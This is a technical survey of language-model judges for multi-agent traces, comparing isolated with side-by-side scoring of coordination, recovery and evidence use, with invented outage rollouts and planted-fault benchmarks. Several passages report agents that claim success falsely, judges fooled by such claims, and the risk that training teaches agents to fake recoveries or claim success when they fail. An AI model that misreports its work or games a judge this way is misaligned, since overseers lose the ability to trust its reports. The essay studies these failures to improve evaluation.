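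Pairwise judging still involved more reading in these tests. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) give each method the same dollar budget. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles 128 solutions into random groups of four, scores each group in one call, reshuffles, and averages the scores over several rounds. On math and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the strongest alternative, which was either isolated scoring or Singh and colleagues' pairwise method. On programming problems, all three methods were about equally accurate.

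To explain why a larger budget stops helping, Buvanesh and colleagues split the judge's errors into two parts. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge scores a particular wrong solution at least as high as a particular correct one. Then

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p),$$

where $p^2$ is the squared bias and $p(1-p)$ is the variance. If $p$ is 0.2, the judge usually gets the pair right, and averaging repeated scores will remove most of the remaining errors. If $p$ is 0.8, the variance is the same, but averaging makes the judge more reliably wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with a large enough budget, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

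The earlier calculation, in which three isolated scores did about as well as one joint call, assumed that all errors were random. But in Buvanesh and colleagues' tests, isolated scoring also had more bias than joint scoring, and averaging would not remove that bias. Increasing the group from four solutions to eight, however, made joint scoring more biased on programming problems. With very similar agent traces, bias might start to rise in smaller groups, because the judge has to read much more for each candidate.

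Comparing responses can help a judge even when it has a good rubric. *MENLO* (2025) uses detailed rubrics to grade how natural chatbot responses sound to native speakers of 47 languages. Judges that scored two responses together did up to 12.4 points better on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each score level equal weight, than judges that scored one at a time. Adding scored examples to the single-response prompt helped, but an average gap of 5.5 points remained.

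*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which uses models to measure traits of texts such as grandstanding, provides the clearest result in favor of isolated scoring. Its isolated judge saw five scored examples and used probability-weighted averages. On all three collections of texts, it was at least as reliable as pairwise comparison. A well-designed isolated judge can therefore match pairwise comparison on some tasks, but it's unclear whether this design would work for agent traces, where five full examples would take up a lot of space.

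*Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, 2026) proposes scoring candidates separately so that one can't influence the judgment of another. The experiment doesn't settle whether this works. A model writes feedback as if it were a user of some software, then chooses between two versions. Scoring separately did slightly better in one setting and slightly worse in others. However, in the published results a simple word-matching rule did the separate scoring, while a language model did the side-by-side selection. The quality measure also mostly rewards correct length and format.

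Of these studies, only Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared the two methods on records of complete agent runs, and they also changed the judge's input and prompt. The OPPO team used real runs too, but its final judge chose among the agents' responses. None of the studies reports separate accuracy for coordination, recovery or evidence use, so the gains in the table are for overall judgment.

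| Study | What the judge read | Isolated | Side by side | Real agent traces? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu | descriptions of simulated flights | 55–57% of pairs right | 64–66% | no |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | reasoning about images | 52.3% after training | 54.7% | no |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | desktop runs, with summaries in the side-by-side condition | 50.4% of tasks | 60.2% | yes |
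| OPPO AI Agent Team | responses from agent runs | 59.4% of questions | 63.0% | real runs, but the judge chose among responses |
| Singh and colleagues | software fixes | 28.3% of bugs | 33.3% | no, only the agent's code changes |
| Buvanesh and colleagues | math, puzzle and code solutions | level on code | 2–7 points above the best alternative on math and puzzles | no |
| *MENLO* | chatbot responses | lower | up to 12.4 points higher | no |
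| *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* | social-science texts | equal or better | equal or worse | no |
| Maiorano | simulated user feedback | mixed | mixed | no |

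## Judging coordination and recovery in a multi-agent trace

To test whether judges notice coordination and recovery better when they compare traces side by side, researchers first have to specify what each looks like in a trace. In the outage example, the signs of poor coordination are that the verifiers in A and D approve without checking and that the disk check in C is repeated. B shows recovery when its solver notices the wrong host name and fetches the right log.

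### Signs of coordination

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, judged coordination with four yes/no questions about a transcript. They gave each of two copies of a model half the information for a puzzle that one copy could usually solve with all of it, and let the copies talk. A judge model then read the conversations one at a time and answered the four questions for each. Four experts answered the same questions for 100 of the conversations. The table gives an equivalent of each behavior in the outage and the kappa scores for agreement.

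| Behavior | Equivalent in the outage | Experts with one another | Judge with expert majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim has a source | The solver takes its claim about the disk from a log line | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| One agent asks the other for a specific fact | The verifier asks which server the log came from | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| The agents combine what they know before deciding | The team sets the symptoms beside the log line before naming a cause | 0.69 | 0.73 |
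| The receiving agent reworks the answer | The verifier compares the diagnosis with the log | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The judge agreed least with the experts on the last question, which would catch the careless verifiers in A and D. In one conversation that failed on this point, an agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, described that square as open in the next lines, and planned its route through it. The agent ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner could not catch the contradiction.

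These behaviors seem to affect results. When Sun and colleagues added instructions for all four to the agents' prompts, the pairs recovered about 38% of the performance they had lost by working together (95% interval 24% to 52%). But 13% of the failed conversations showed all four behaviors, so a judge can't infer success from good coordination. The judge's questions also relied on the puzzles' known solutions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that judging less structured work, such as sorting through bug reports, would require human labels or another way to verify claims.

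Some judges use a much broader question. *Mimosa Framework* (2026), which evolves teams of agents for scientific work, has a judge score "Agent Collaboration" from 0 to 1, based on how data flows between agents and how they handle errors. The paper does not settle how closely these scores track success on individual tasks. A single score would also not show whether a team lost points for a bad hand-off or a failed repair.

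Counting the checks in a trace is a poor way to judge whether they helped. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two kinds of team that wrote reports on 43 laptops. The teams had the same roles, models and tools, but a manager could send work back for revision in only one kind. Those teams used 51.5% more tokens and produced no measurable improvement. Their first drafts were about as hedged as the other teams' reports, but when told to revise, the writer mostly kept the text and added words like "may" and "could". A rubric that rewards review whether or not it helps would give these teams credit for such revisions.

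The evidence that revision made the reports worse is weaker. Five judge models scored each finished report separately and gave slightly higher scores to the unmanaged teams' reports, but their absolute scores agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.30). Two people compared the reports for 20 of the laptops side by side and preferred the unmanaged team's report in only 21 of 39 choices. Their agreement with each other was also low (kappa 0.30), which suggests that the reports were hard for people to rank even side by side.

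### Signs of recovery

The hard part of measuring recovery is deciding what counts as recovering, since tool failures themselves usually leave an error message. *PALADIN* (2025), which trains agents to cope with failing tools, measures recovery by dividing the number of failures an agent recovered from by the number it encountered.

Suppose the solver asks for a log, the request times out, and the solver sends the same request again. *When Tools Fail* (2026) counts this as recovery if the fault was temporary. It also gives credit for finding another route, or for stopping when the task has become impossible. *LiveClawBench* (2026) measures how often an agent responds to an error by changing the call's arguments or switching tools, so an identical retry doesn't count. In *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), a language model decides whether the step after a failure acknowledges the failure and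 tries a sensible alternative, and repeatedly calling the same failed tool counts as a failure to adapt. An agent that keeps retrying a flaky server could therefore score well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

Rollout B's mistake produced no error message, because the request for the wrong server's log succeeded. *LiveClawBench* finds errors by searching for keywords, so it would miss this one. This is a good reason to have a language model read the trace, but Rollout B's trace alone is enough to show the mismatched host name and the correction.

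In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) give an agent a partly finished plan that contains an error, such as a missing dependency or a redundant tool call, and ask it to explain what went wrong and revise the plan. A judge scores each response on its own, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of 13 items, including whether the agent found the root cause, whether it changed only what needed changing, and whether it also repaired later steps that the error had damaged. The judge's scores exactly matched human scores about 81% of the time. That figure may be somewhat high, because Guan and colleagues refined the judge's prompt using the human annotations.

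The items revealed weaknesses that completion rates did not show. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually completed 94.8% of the easier tasks, but scored only 55.2 out of 100 on the quality of its revised plans. Agents had the most trouble diagnosing redundant calls. GPT-4o mini's diagnosis score was 31.9 for these errors and 57.4 for incorrect parameters. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-flash also did worst on redundancy. A redundant call usually works, so nothing in the log marks it as a mistake. A judge looking at rollout C faces a similar problem, so comparing rollouts could plausibly help it notice needless work.

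Still, Guan and colleagues got useful training data from isolated scores. They paired responses to the same task whose total scores differed by more than 5 points out of 15, and trained a small model to prefer the higher-scoring one. On the easier tasks, this raised the completion rate from 92.4% to 94.3% and a measure of efficient tool use from 21.3 to 26.2. Neither measure depends on a judge. Because the pairs had such large score gaps, these results are little evidence that the judge can separate two similar repairs.

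### AgensFlow's RelativeJudge

Koenigstein's AgensFlow, released in May 2026, instead scores coordination and recovery by comparison. The framework routes a task through a team of agents. At each step, it either chooses which role to run next, with which instructions and model, or skips the step. It learns from the scores of completed runs.

Those scores come from a component called RelativeJudge, modeled on RULER. The judge reads several trajectories together and scores each from 0 to 1 on four axes: goal achievement, grounding (whether claims have support), coordination and recovery. A weighted sum of the axes gives the quality score $Q$. AgensFlow then subtracts penalties for cost and retries:

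$$r = 1.0\,Q - 0.3\,C - 0.15\,\rho,$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens divided by 8,000 and $\rho$ is the number of retries. With invented scores and equal weights on the four axes, the outage rollouts might come out as follows:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal achievement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grounding | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coordination | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Recovery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
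| Quality | 0.450 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Tokens | 1,600 | 4,800 | 7,200 |
| Cost penalty | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.270 |
| Reward | 0.390 | 0.695 | 0.405 |

B has the highest reward by a clear margin, while A and C nearly tie. C's quality score is 0.225 higher than A's because C found the evidence, but the cost penalty cancels almost all of that lead. The reward can therefore barely discourage guessing, even when the judge identifies exactly what was wrong with A.

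The retry penalty can also outweigh the credit for recovery. Suppose B's detour had been a timeout followed by a successful retry. Scoring 0.9 for recovery instead of a neutral 0.5 adds 0.10 to B's quality, but the retry penalty subtracts 0.15. B would then score lower than an otherwise identical run with no timeout, even though it handled the problem well.

Unlike GRPO, AgensFlow also stores the average relative score for each routing choice over many runs and favors choices with high averages. Because scores from different groups aren't strictly comparable, those averages may partly reflect how good the competing trajectories were when AgensFlow tried each choice.

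It's also unclear which trajectories the judge compares, because Koenigstein describes them in some places as runs of the same task and in others as peers of the same class. Three attempts to diagnose the full disk show how much checking that outage needed. Diagnoses of a full disk and an expired certificate might belong to the same class, but one could need twice as many checks as the other, and the judge might then penalize the team that got the harder problem. Anyone reusing RelativeJudge would need to check which kind of group the code builds.

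### What the gains by task class measure

Koenigstein claims that comparison makes a judge more sensitive to coordination, recovery and evidence use. OpenPipe's claim for RULER is more general: ranking several solutions is easier for a language model than scoring them in isolation. AgensFlow might seem to support Koenigstein's claim, because its largest gains came on tasks that Koenigstein calls coordination-heavy.

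The test used 60 invented security-advisory tasks in eight classes. The table compares a fixed sequence of seven steps with AgensFlow's learned routing. Every number in it is a RelativeJudge score from a later audit by three judge models. The rows run from the lowest baseline to the highest.

| Task class | Fixed sequence | Learned routing | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness of mitigation advice | 0.658 | 0.790 | +0.131 |
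| Comparing a pair of vendors | 0.673 | 0.829 | +0.156 |
| Combining documents from several vendors | 0.675 | 0.857 | +0.181 |
| Single document | 0.758 | 0.847 | +0.089 |
| Synthesis | 0.776 | 0.827 | +0.050 |
| Derived from procedures | 0.794 | 0.798 | +0.004 |
| Ambiguous, outside the documents | 0.802 | 0.778 | −0.024 |
| Procedural | 0.848 | 0.806 | −0.042 |

These numbers compare two ways of routing work, and RelativeJudge scored both. Koenigstein also tested learned routing without the option to skip steps and learned routing that started from experience on another set of tasks. No version learned from an isolated judge, so the results can't show what comparing trajectories contributed.

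The scores in the table don't show that coordination affected the judge's scoring, because they combine all four axes and "coordination-heavy" describes the tasks. Learned routing could have gained 0.18 on the multi-vendor tasks by finding more correct answers, even if the judge's scores didn't depend on how the agents worked together.

The three classes with the lowest baseline scores gained the most, and among the rest, the gains shrink steadily as the baseline rises. With learned routing, every class scored between 0.78 and 0.86. Coordination-heavy tasks may benefit most from flexible routing, but the same pattern would appear if learned routing brought every class to about the same level. Chance probably contributed too, since each class averages only seven or eight tasks and the fixed sequence ran only once. A class that happened to do badly in that run would tend to improve in the next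 one under any routing.

### What a judge can learn from the other rollouts

The best argument for Koenigstein's claim is that the other rollouts contain information about the task. C's second disk check might look like sensible caution if the judge reads C alone, but it looks unnecessary next to B, which reached the same diagnosis with a single check. The judge can use B as a standard for how much verification a full disk requires, so it doesn't need one beforehand.

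Peer traces can be even more informative about recovery. Suppose one solver gives up after a log request times out, while another waits, retries and gets the log. A judge that sees only the first trace can't tell whether giving up was reasonable. If both solvers met the same fault, the second trace shows that it was temporary and a retry would have worked.

But this only works when the rollouts differ. If all three verifiers approve without looking at the log, the judge has to rely on the rubric, as it would when scoring one rollout alone. The other rollouts can also set a bad standard. If two of three teams repeat every check, the efficient third team may look careless.

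A judge can also spot many faults without seeing other traces. C's disk check appears twice in its own log, and a rubric item about repeated steps would direct an isolated judge to the repetition. Mohammadi's isolated judge likewise needed only the trace and instructions to check each step. If comparison helps in judging the process, it should help most with questions a judge can't answer from one trace, such as whether a different check was worth doing or whether a retry would have worked.

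Developers can often supply that information in another way. *When Tools Fail* measures how efficiently an agent recovers by comparing its tool calls with the smallest number that could have completed the task after the fault, so it needs no second rollout. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses an intermediate method. A judge looks for errors and recovery strategies in 4,032 traces, reading each one next to the best run on the same task. This gives every trace a good standard of comparison, rather than whichever runs happen to be in its group. However, the judge also sees both runs' scores, so it may look harder for mistakes in a run with a low score.

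### When only one run meets a fault

Runs are hardest to compare fairly when it depends on chance which of them encounter errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes benchmarks in which this will happen regularly. One gives each tool a random chance of failing, and another uses live servers that impose real rate limits, so two attempts at the same task can face quite different conditions.

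Suppose B's log request times out and C's doesn't. The fairest option is probably to leave the recovery axis out of C's score, as An and colleagues did with their search axis when it didn't apply. With the scores from the AgensFlow example, this raises C's quality from 0.675 to 0.733, because its remaining axes average more than the neutral 0.5. But B and C are then scored on different axes, and a harsh recovery score for B could reverse their order even if the two teams were equally capable.

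Faults that the agents cause themselves need a different rule. B chose the wrong server, so its recovery deserves some credit but shouldn't put it ahead of a run that chose correctly the first time. Otherwise, training could teach agents to make small mistakes and fix them.

A judge comparing two systems may credit an agent with a recovery that its framework mostly handled. Google's agent framework, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance, and other frameworks offer similar help.

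Developers can make all the rollouts in a group face the same environment faults. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tested this with a small model that learned to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. Each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, a rate limit or out-of-date information. The eight rollouts in a group each drew their own faults in the ordinary setup and shared the same faults in the paired setup. Sakib tied each fault to a particular tool, record and attempt number instead of to a position in the run, so two agents that made the same request would meet the same fault even if one made it later in its run.

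To see why this helps, let $\sigma_{\text{env}}^2$ be the part of the variance in rewards that comes from the draw of faults, and $\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2$ the rest. The variance of the difference between two rollouts' rewards is

$$2(\sigma_{\text{env}}^2+\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2) \quad\text{with separate faults, and}\quad 2\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2 \quad\text{with shared faults.}$$

Sakib calls the environment's share of the total variance the luck share. It was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training. At 0.35, sharing the faults reduces the variance of a comparison by 35%, so an equally precise average would require about 1.5 times as many comparisons with separate faults.

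Agents trained on shared faults completed 66.8% of test tasks at the same fault rate, compared with 61.8% for the others. They finished ahead in all three repetitions, by 1 to 10 points. But the experiment missed its main preregistered criterion, which required faster learning throughout training in every repetition, because the shared-fault agents learned very slightly more slowly in one. Sakib also shows mathematically that reducing noise in the rewards doesn't always reduce noise in the training updates. Sharing faults is therefore a promising but unproven way to improve training.

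Sharing faults also had a clear drawback. In a little over half of the groups with shared faults, all eight rollouts got the same reward, compared with about 13% of groups with separate faults. If a shared fault makes a task impossible, every rollout fails and the group provides no training signal. Sakib's grader was a program that checked only the final state of the database. A judge that read the traces could still distinguish an agent that stopped safely from one that kept making harmful changes, so judging recovery could help here. But the judge in the lunar-lander experiment was poor at telling similar failures apart.

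Rollouts given the same faults may not all encounter them, either. Rollout A never calls a tool, so it can't experience a timeout. *When Tools Fail* measures recovery only in runs that encountered the fault, so an agent can't earn credit by avoiding it. A's recovery axis should be blank, and its evidence axis should reflect its failure to look anything up.

### An experiment that would test the claim

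A fair test needs four conditions, which vary what the judge reads and whether it reads the rollouts together. The table shows the expected result for each condition in the outage example.

| | One rollout per prompt | Whole group in one prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | A, B and C tie, apart from noise | A, B and C tie, apart from noise |
| Full traces | B beats A; C's score depends on the judge's own standard for needless checks | B beats A; B provides a standard for judging C |

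The difference between the two rows shows what the trace contributes. The difference between the two cells in the bottom row tests Koenigstein's claim if both judges use the same model, rubric and scale, and read each trace the same number of times.

The experiment needs a separate answer key for each axis. Researchers could plant specific faults in good traces, such as a repeated check or a missing hand-off, and have experts label other traces to check that the results apply to natural mistakes. If comparison raised accuracy by 5 points on both coordination and goal achievement, it would make the judge better in general without making it especially sensitive to coordination.

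All the rollouts in a group should attempt the same task and face the same environment faults. In some groups, every rollout should share a flaw, to test whether comparison makes the judge overlook it. Pairwise accuracy can't measure that because the correct result is a tie, so the judge would also have to mark whether each rollout has the flaw.

If exactly one of the two judges is right on a quarter of the pairs, the experiment would need about 800 pairs per axis to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy. Existing expert labels aren't enough. Sun and colleagues' 100 labeled conversations are spread over 31 tasks, or about three per task, and their experts often disagreed about individual behaviors, so a new set would need several experts per trace.

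I would add a fifth condition in which the judge reads one trace at a time, along with a short note stating which checks the diagnosis requires and whether each tool fault was temporary. If this judge did as well as the group judge, the benefit of seeing the other rollouts would come from the information they contain about the task. A developer could then write that information into the rubric once instead of putting every trace in the same prompt.

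## Judging evidence use, and tests with planted faults

Evidence use is easier to test than coordination or recovery, because the tool results either support a claim or don't. A researcher can take a good trajectory, remove the support for one claim, and see whether the judge rates it lower.

### Removing the log line from rollout B

Rollout B's solver quotes a log line showing that no disk space remains. Suppose a researcher deletes that line from the log and changes nothing else. In the edited copy, B′, the diagnosis is still correct, but the solver now quotes a line that its tool never returned, and the verifier still approves the quotation.

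A judge that gives B 0.9 for evidence use and B′ 0.3 has compared the quotation with the log, while one that gives both 0.9 has probably accepted the agents' claims without checking them. The runs have the same style and answer and almost the same length, so these cannot explain a gap between the scores.

The difficulty of the test depends on the edit. If the researcher deleted the whole log request, B′ would look like rollout A, and a judge could catch the fault just by noticing that the team never called a tool. An and colleagues' deletion test was also fairly easy, because their judge knew what evidence to look for.

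When a judge gives verdicts instead of scores, its detection rate can be misleading. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate of false alarms on the same runs before the edit:

$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty runs} - \text{flag rate on their clean originals}.$$

One judge in that experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs. It also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its $\Delta$ was about zero.

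Planted faults can also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi ran a real agent for 60 episodes at the same simulated support desk, and a program found 13 in which the agent had stopped too early. A judge that read every step flagged 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops Mohammadi had planted. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, while none of the planted early stops ended that way.

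### Faults in research agents' runs

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations. Its benchmark pairs an original run or report with a copy that contains one of 17 types of fault.

| Where the fault is | Types of fault | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | repeating the same searches, reflecting without changing course, ignoring relevant evidence, inventing evidence | 140 |
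| Tool use | wrong tool, dropped constraint, wrong argument, irrelevant result, wrong source for a claim, claim that no source supports | 132 |
| Final report | incomplete coverage, drifting off topic, bad citation, missing evidence, fabrication, poor writing, incoherence | 200 |

A language model made each edit by rewriting a single step or passage. Two annotators then checked that the copy contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit caused no other major problem. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.86). The originals could have other flaws, as long as the target fault was absent where the edit was made. This is reasonable because those flaws are in both versions and shouldn't affect which one is better.

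In the main test, the judge scores each version alone and is right only if it gives the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 14 judges, including the best in each column.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
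| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

Faults in the process weren't always harder to detect than faults in the report. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on tool-use faults and worst on reasoning faults, while Qwen3-32B detected almost nothing except faults in the report.

These figures make the judges look worse than they are. A tie counts as a miss, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin flip. Qwen3-32B probably gave equal scores to most of the reasoning pairs, since even random guesses would have got some of them right. Some of the edits are also tiny. For example, one only changes "admits" to "admit" in a report about differential equations, so giving both versions the same score out of 5 isn't much of a failure.

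The results for unsupported claims are more worrying. In 54 of the tool-use pairs, the edit gave a claim the wrong source or added a claim that no source supported, much like the quotation in B′. The best judge on these pairs, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on only 51.9%. GPT-5.4 was right on only 37.0% of them, although it was right on 10 of the 11 pairs in which the agent chose the wrong tool. A judge can often spot a wrong tool choice from the request alone, but to check a source it has to find the source and compare it with the claim.

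Judges did better when they had less to search. When the judge scored only the edited step, with the earlier steps as context, accuracy on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But this version of the test shows the judge where to look. A developer wouldn't know which step was faulty, so the judge would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm on each.

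### Picking the sound run from a group

*Time to REFLECT* also tests whether judges can pick the original from a group that includes 4 to 7 faulty copies. Here too, the judge scores each trace in isolation, and it succeeds if the original scores higher than every copy. Accuracy is lower than with single pairs, and it falls most for faults in the process. Because the judge never sees several traces in one prompt, the drop is not evidence about side-by-side judging.

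Some of the drop is arithmetic. Suppose a judge gives B 8 out of 10, three faulty copies 6, and a fourth faulty copy 8. The judge is right on three of the four pairs but fails on the group because the fourth copy ties with B. A judge that scored at random, without ties, would be right on half of all pairs but would pick the original in only one in five groups with four faulty copies, and one in eight groups with seven.

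Comparing the runs directly might reduce the problem, since it can break ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that when a judge scored chatbot responses one at a time, 67% of pairs tied. Choosing the better of two responses by these scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would achieve, while comparing the two directly achieved 61.2%.

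*Time to REFLECT* includes some pairwise judging but discusses the results only in connection with cost. The most accurate settings combined pairwise comparison with written reasoning, so either could have caused the improvement. The benchmark is good evidence that judges scoring one trajectory at a time miss many unsupported claims, but it doesn't show whether judges comparing trajectories side by side miss fewer.

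### BabelJudge's nine trajectory faults

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes a test in which the judge does see both versions together. It reads a good trajectory and a damaged copy, in both orders, and picks the better one. KC defines nine ways to damage a trajectory:

- change the value of an argument
- replace a tool's name with that of another tool
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
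- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
- remove an intermediate step
- alter what a tool returned
- stop the run halfway
- pad the run with repeated steps

Three of the measures are specific to agents. Argument accuracy is how often the judge prefers the original run to one with a wrong or missing argument. Hallucination detection is how often it prefers the original to a run that calls an undefined tool. Trajectory-length bias is how often it prefers the padded run.

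KC reports no results for agent trajectories. Its only experiment tested one 7-billion-parameter judge on ordinary text, using ten original responses in each of four languages. The judge preferred a response padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 judgments in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. These results are weak evidence of how a stronger judge would handle padded agent logs.

The method also assumes that every edit makes the run worse. Removing an intermediate step from rollout C might remove its repeated disk check, which would improve the run. The test would then penalize a judge for preferring the better run. Padding rollout B is safer, because it produces a run like rollout C and tests whether the judge detects needless work.

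If the judge also scored each trajectory alone, BabelJudge could show which faults it catches only side by side.

### Contrast against divided attention

Seeing runs side by side could make it easier or harder for a judge to assess how each one uses evidence. Suppose runs B and C fetch the same log, and B misquotes it while C quotes it accurately. The judge can see from the conflicting quotations that something is wrong and where to look. But it also has to read more text, check more claims and keep track of which run found what. It might credit run A with evidence that only B collected.

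Let $d_1$ be the probability that a judge catches an unsupported claim when it reads the run alone, and $d_g$ the probability that it catches the claim from that run's own log when it reads a group. Let $c$ be the probability that contrast with another run exposes a claim the judge would otherwise have missed. The group judge then catches the claim with probability

$$d_g+(1-d_g)\,c.$$

With invented values of 0.60 for $d_1$ and 0.45 for $d_g$, comparison helps only if $c$ is above $0.15/0.55$, or about 27%. $c$ may be that high if the agent consulted the same source in several runs, but it will be close to zero if the agent didn't look at the log in any other run.

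Longer trajectories are harder to judge, even with one run per prompt. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), where models assess each step of an agent's run, accuracy on individual steps was 4 to 13 points lower on the longest quarter of trajectories, and accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. Small factual errors buried in long text were a common cause. Gemini's accuracy fell fairly little when it reasoned before answering, so the loss isn't inevitable.

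Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, measured how length affects pairwise judging, using 1,171 pairs of tool-using agent runs. General language models compared the two runs side by side, while scalar reward models, which are trained to output a single number, scored each run alone. Both kinds became less accurate on long inputs, but the pairwise judges' accuracy fell more steeply, and several judges did worse than chance above 32,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairwise judges lost accuracy because their prompts contained two full traces.

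However, the longest single run in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens, and the average is below 7,000 in every category. Very few pairs can have exceeded 32,000 tokens, so the collapse may reflect only a few cases. Sorting the runs by number of turns gives nearly the opposite result. In runs with more than 30 turns, the language-model judges were right on 65.8% of pairs and the scalar models on 52.0%, a lead of 13.8 points, compared with 3.4 points in the shortest runs. Different models did the two kinds of judging, so neither result isolates the effect of reading runs together.

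The same benchmark has 361 pairs that test recovery from tool errors. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, judged 75.4% of them correctly, and the best pairwise judge 74.9%. The best accuracy on recovery therefore did not require side-by-side judging, though a general model might still do better with it than without. The judges often gave credit for any retry, even one that repeated the failed call exactly. They also tended to reward tool calls on questions that the agent could have answered directly.

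Buvanesh and colleagues based their warning about larger groups of candidates on code solutions rather than traces. A good test would plant the same fault, a missing log line, in groups of two, four and eight traces, then repeat the test with two traces padded to the combined length of eight. That would separate the effect of more candidates from that of more text.

### When the agent's own account misleads the judge

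A trajectory records both what an agent did and what it claimed to have done, and judges often believe the claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by customer-service agents. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed success in its closing message, for example by saying it had processed a refund, but the final state of the database was wrong.

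Advani tested whether five judge models could tell these false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge considers a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. The best result was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Giving the judges the official task specification, which the agents hadn't seen, didn't raise the best result.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on average, for failed runs in which the agent admitted failure than for runs in which it confidently claimed completion. Training agents with such a judge could teach them to claim success whenever they fail.

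Hiding the agent's claims helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64 without the closing message, and to 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tool outputs. So confident language was only part of the problem. The judges also failed to work out from the tool outputs whether the agent had made the right changes.

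A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks, so the text contained useful clues. But the classifier needed labeled examples, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

A judge told to check each step may still not check the final message. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to otherwise correct replies. A judge that had flagged every fault in the steps caught one of the promises, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times. It caught the other three in only 1 of 42 attempts combined. One of those three was a claim that the agent had also canceled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

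All of these judges read one run at a time. Comparing it with a second run could help, since a canceled subscription mentioned in only one of the two replies would stand out. But the judge might also see the cancellation as extra service and prefer that reply.

### Giving the judge a way to check

A more direct remedy is to let the judge inspect the environment itself. *AJ-Bench* replays the agent's actions to restore the files, database or desktop to their final state. The judge can then open files, query the database or search the web before it decides. This raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13 to 0.72. In the outage, such a judge could check the server's log for the line quoted in B′. However, the server may have changed since the run, and finding the line wouldn't show that the solver had read it. To assess evidence use, the judge also needs the original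 tool results.

Tools can also help a judge search a long record. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair. Each recording shows competent work on a task slightly different from the one in its new instructions, so the researchers didn't have to edit the run. Half of the recordings have more than about 120 steps. Some judges received the whole recording at once, and others could use tools to choose which screenshots to inspect.

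On the harder part of the benchmark, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and mismatched recordings) from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. With the whole recording, Qwen accepted 94% of the matching recordings but also 38% of the mismatched ones. With tools, it wrongly rejected many more matching recordings and caught only slightly more mismatched ones. A judge that chooses what to read can miss the decisive screenshot, so developers should test each model both with tools and with the whole recording.

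Some checks don't require a judge. Code can search the tool results in B′ for the quoted line and report that it isn't there. Paraphrased claims are harder, but a judge can check them one at a time against the source they cite. A developer could run these checks separately for each rollout, then give the group judge the traces with the results attached. A group judge with a grounding axis, like the one in AgensFlow, would then have much less to verify while comparing the runs. As with Behavior Judge's summaries, though, any mistake in the checks would carry over into the comparison.

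## Irrelevant features, forced differences and the influence of other candidates

A judge can prefer a run for the wrong reasons even when verified evidence is attached to each trace. The strongest evidence that comparison makes this worse is in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, where Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote chatbot responses to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the content. The new style reversed about 35% of preferences when judges compared two responses side by side, but only about 9% when they scored each response alone.

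### The distractor study

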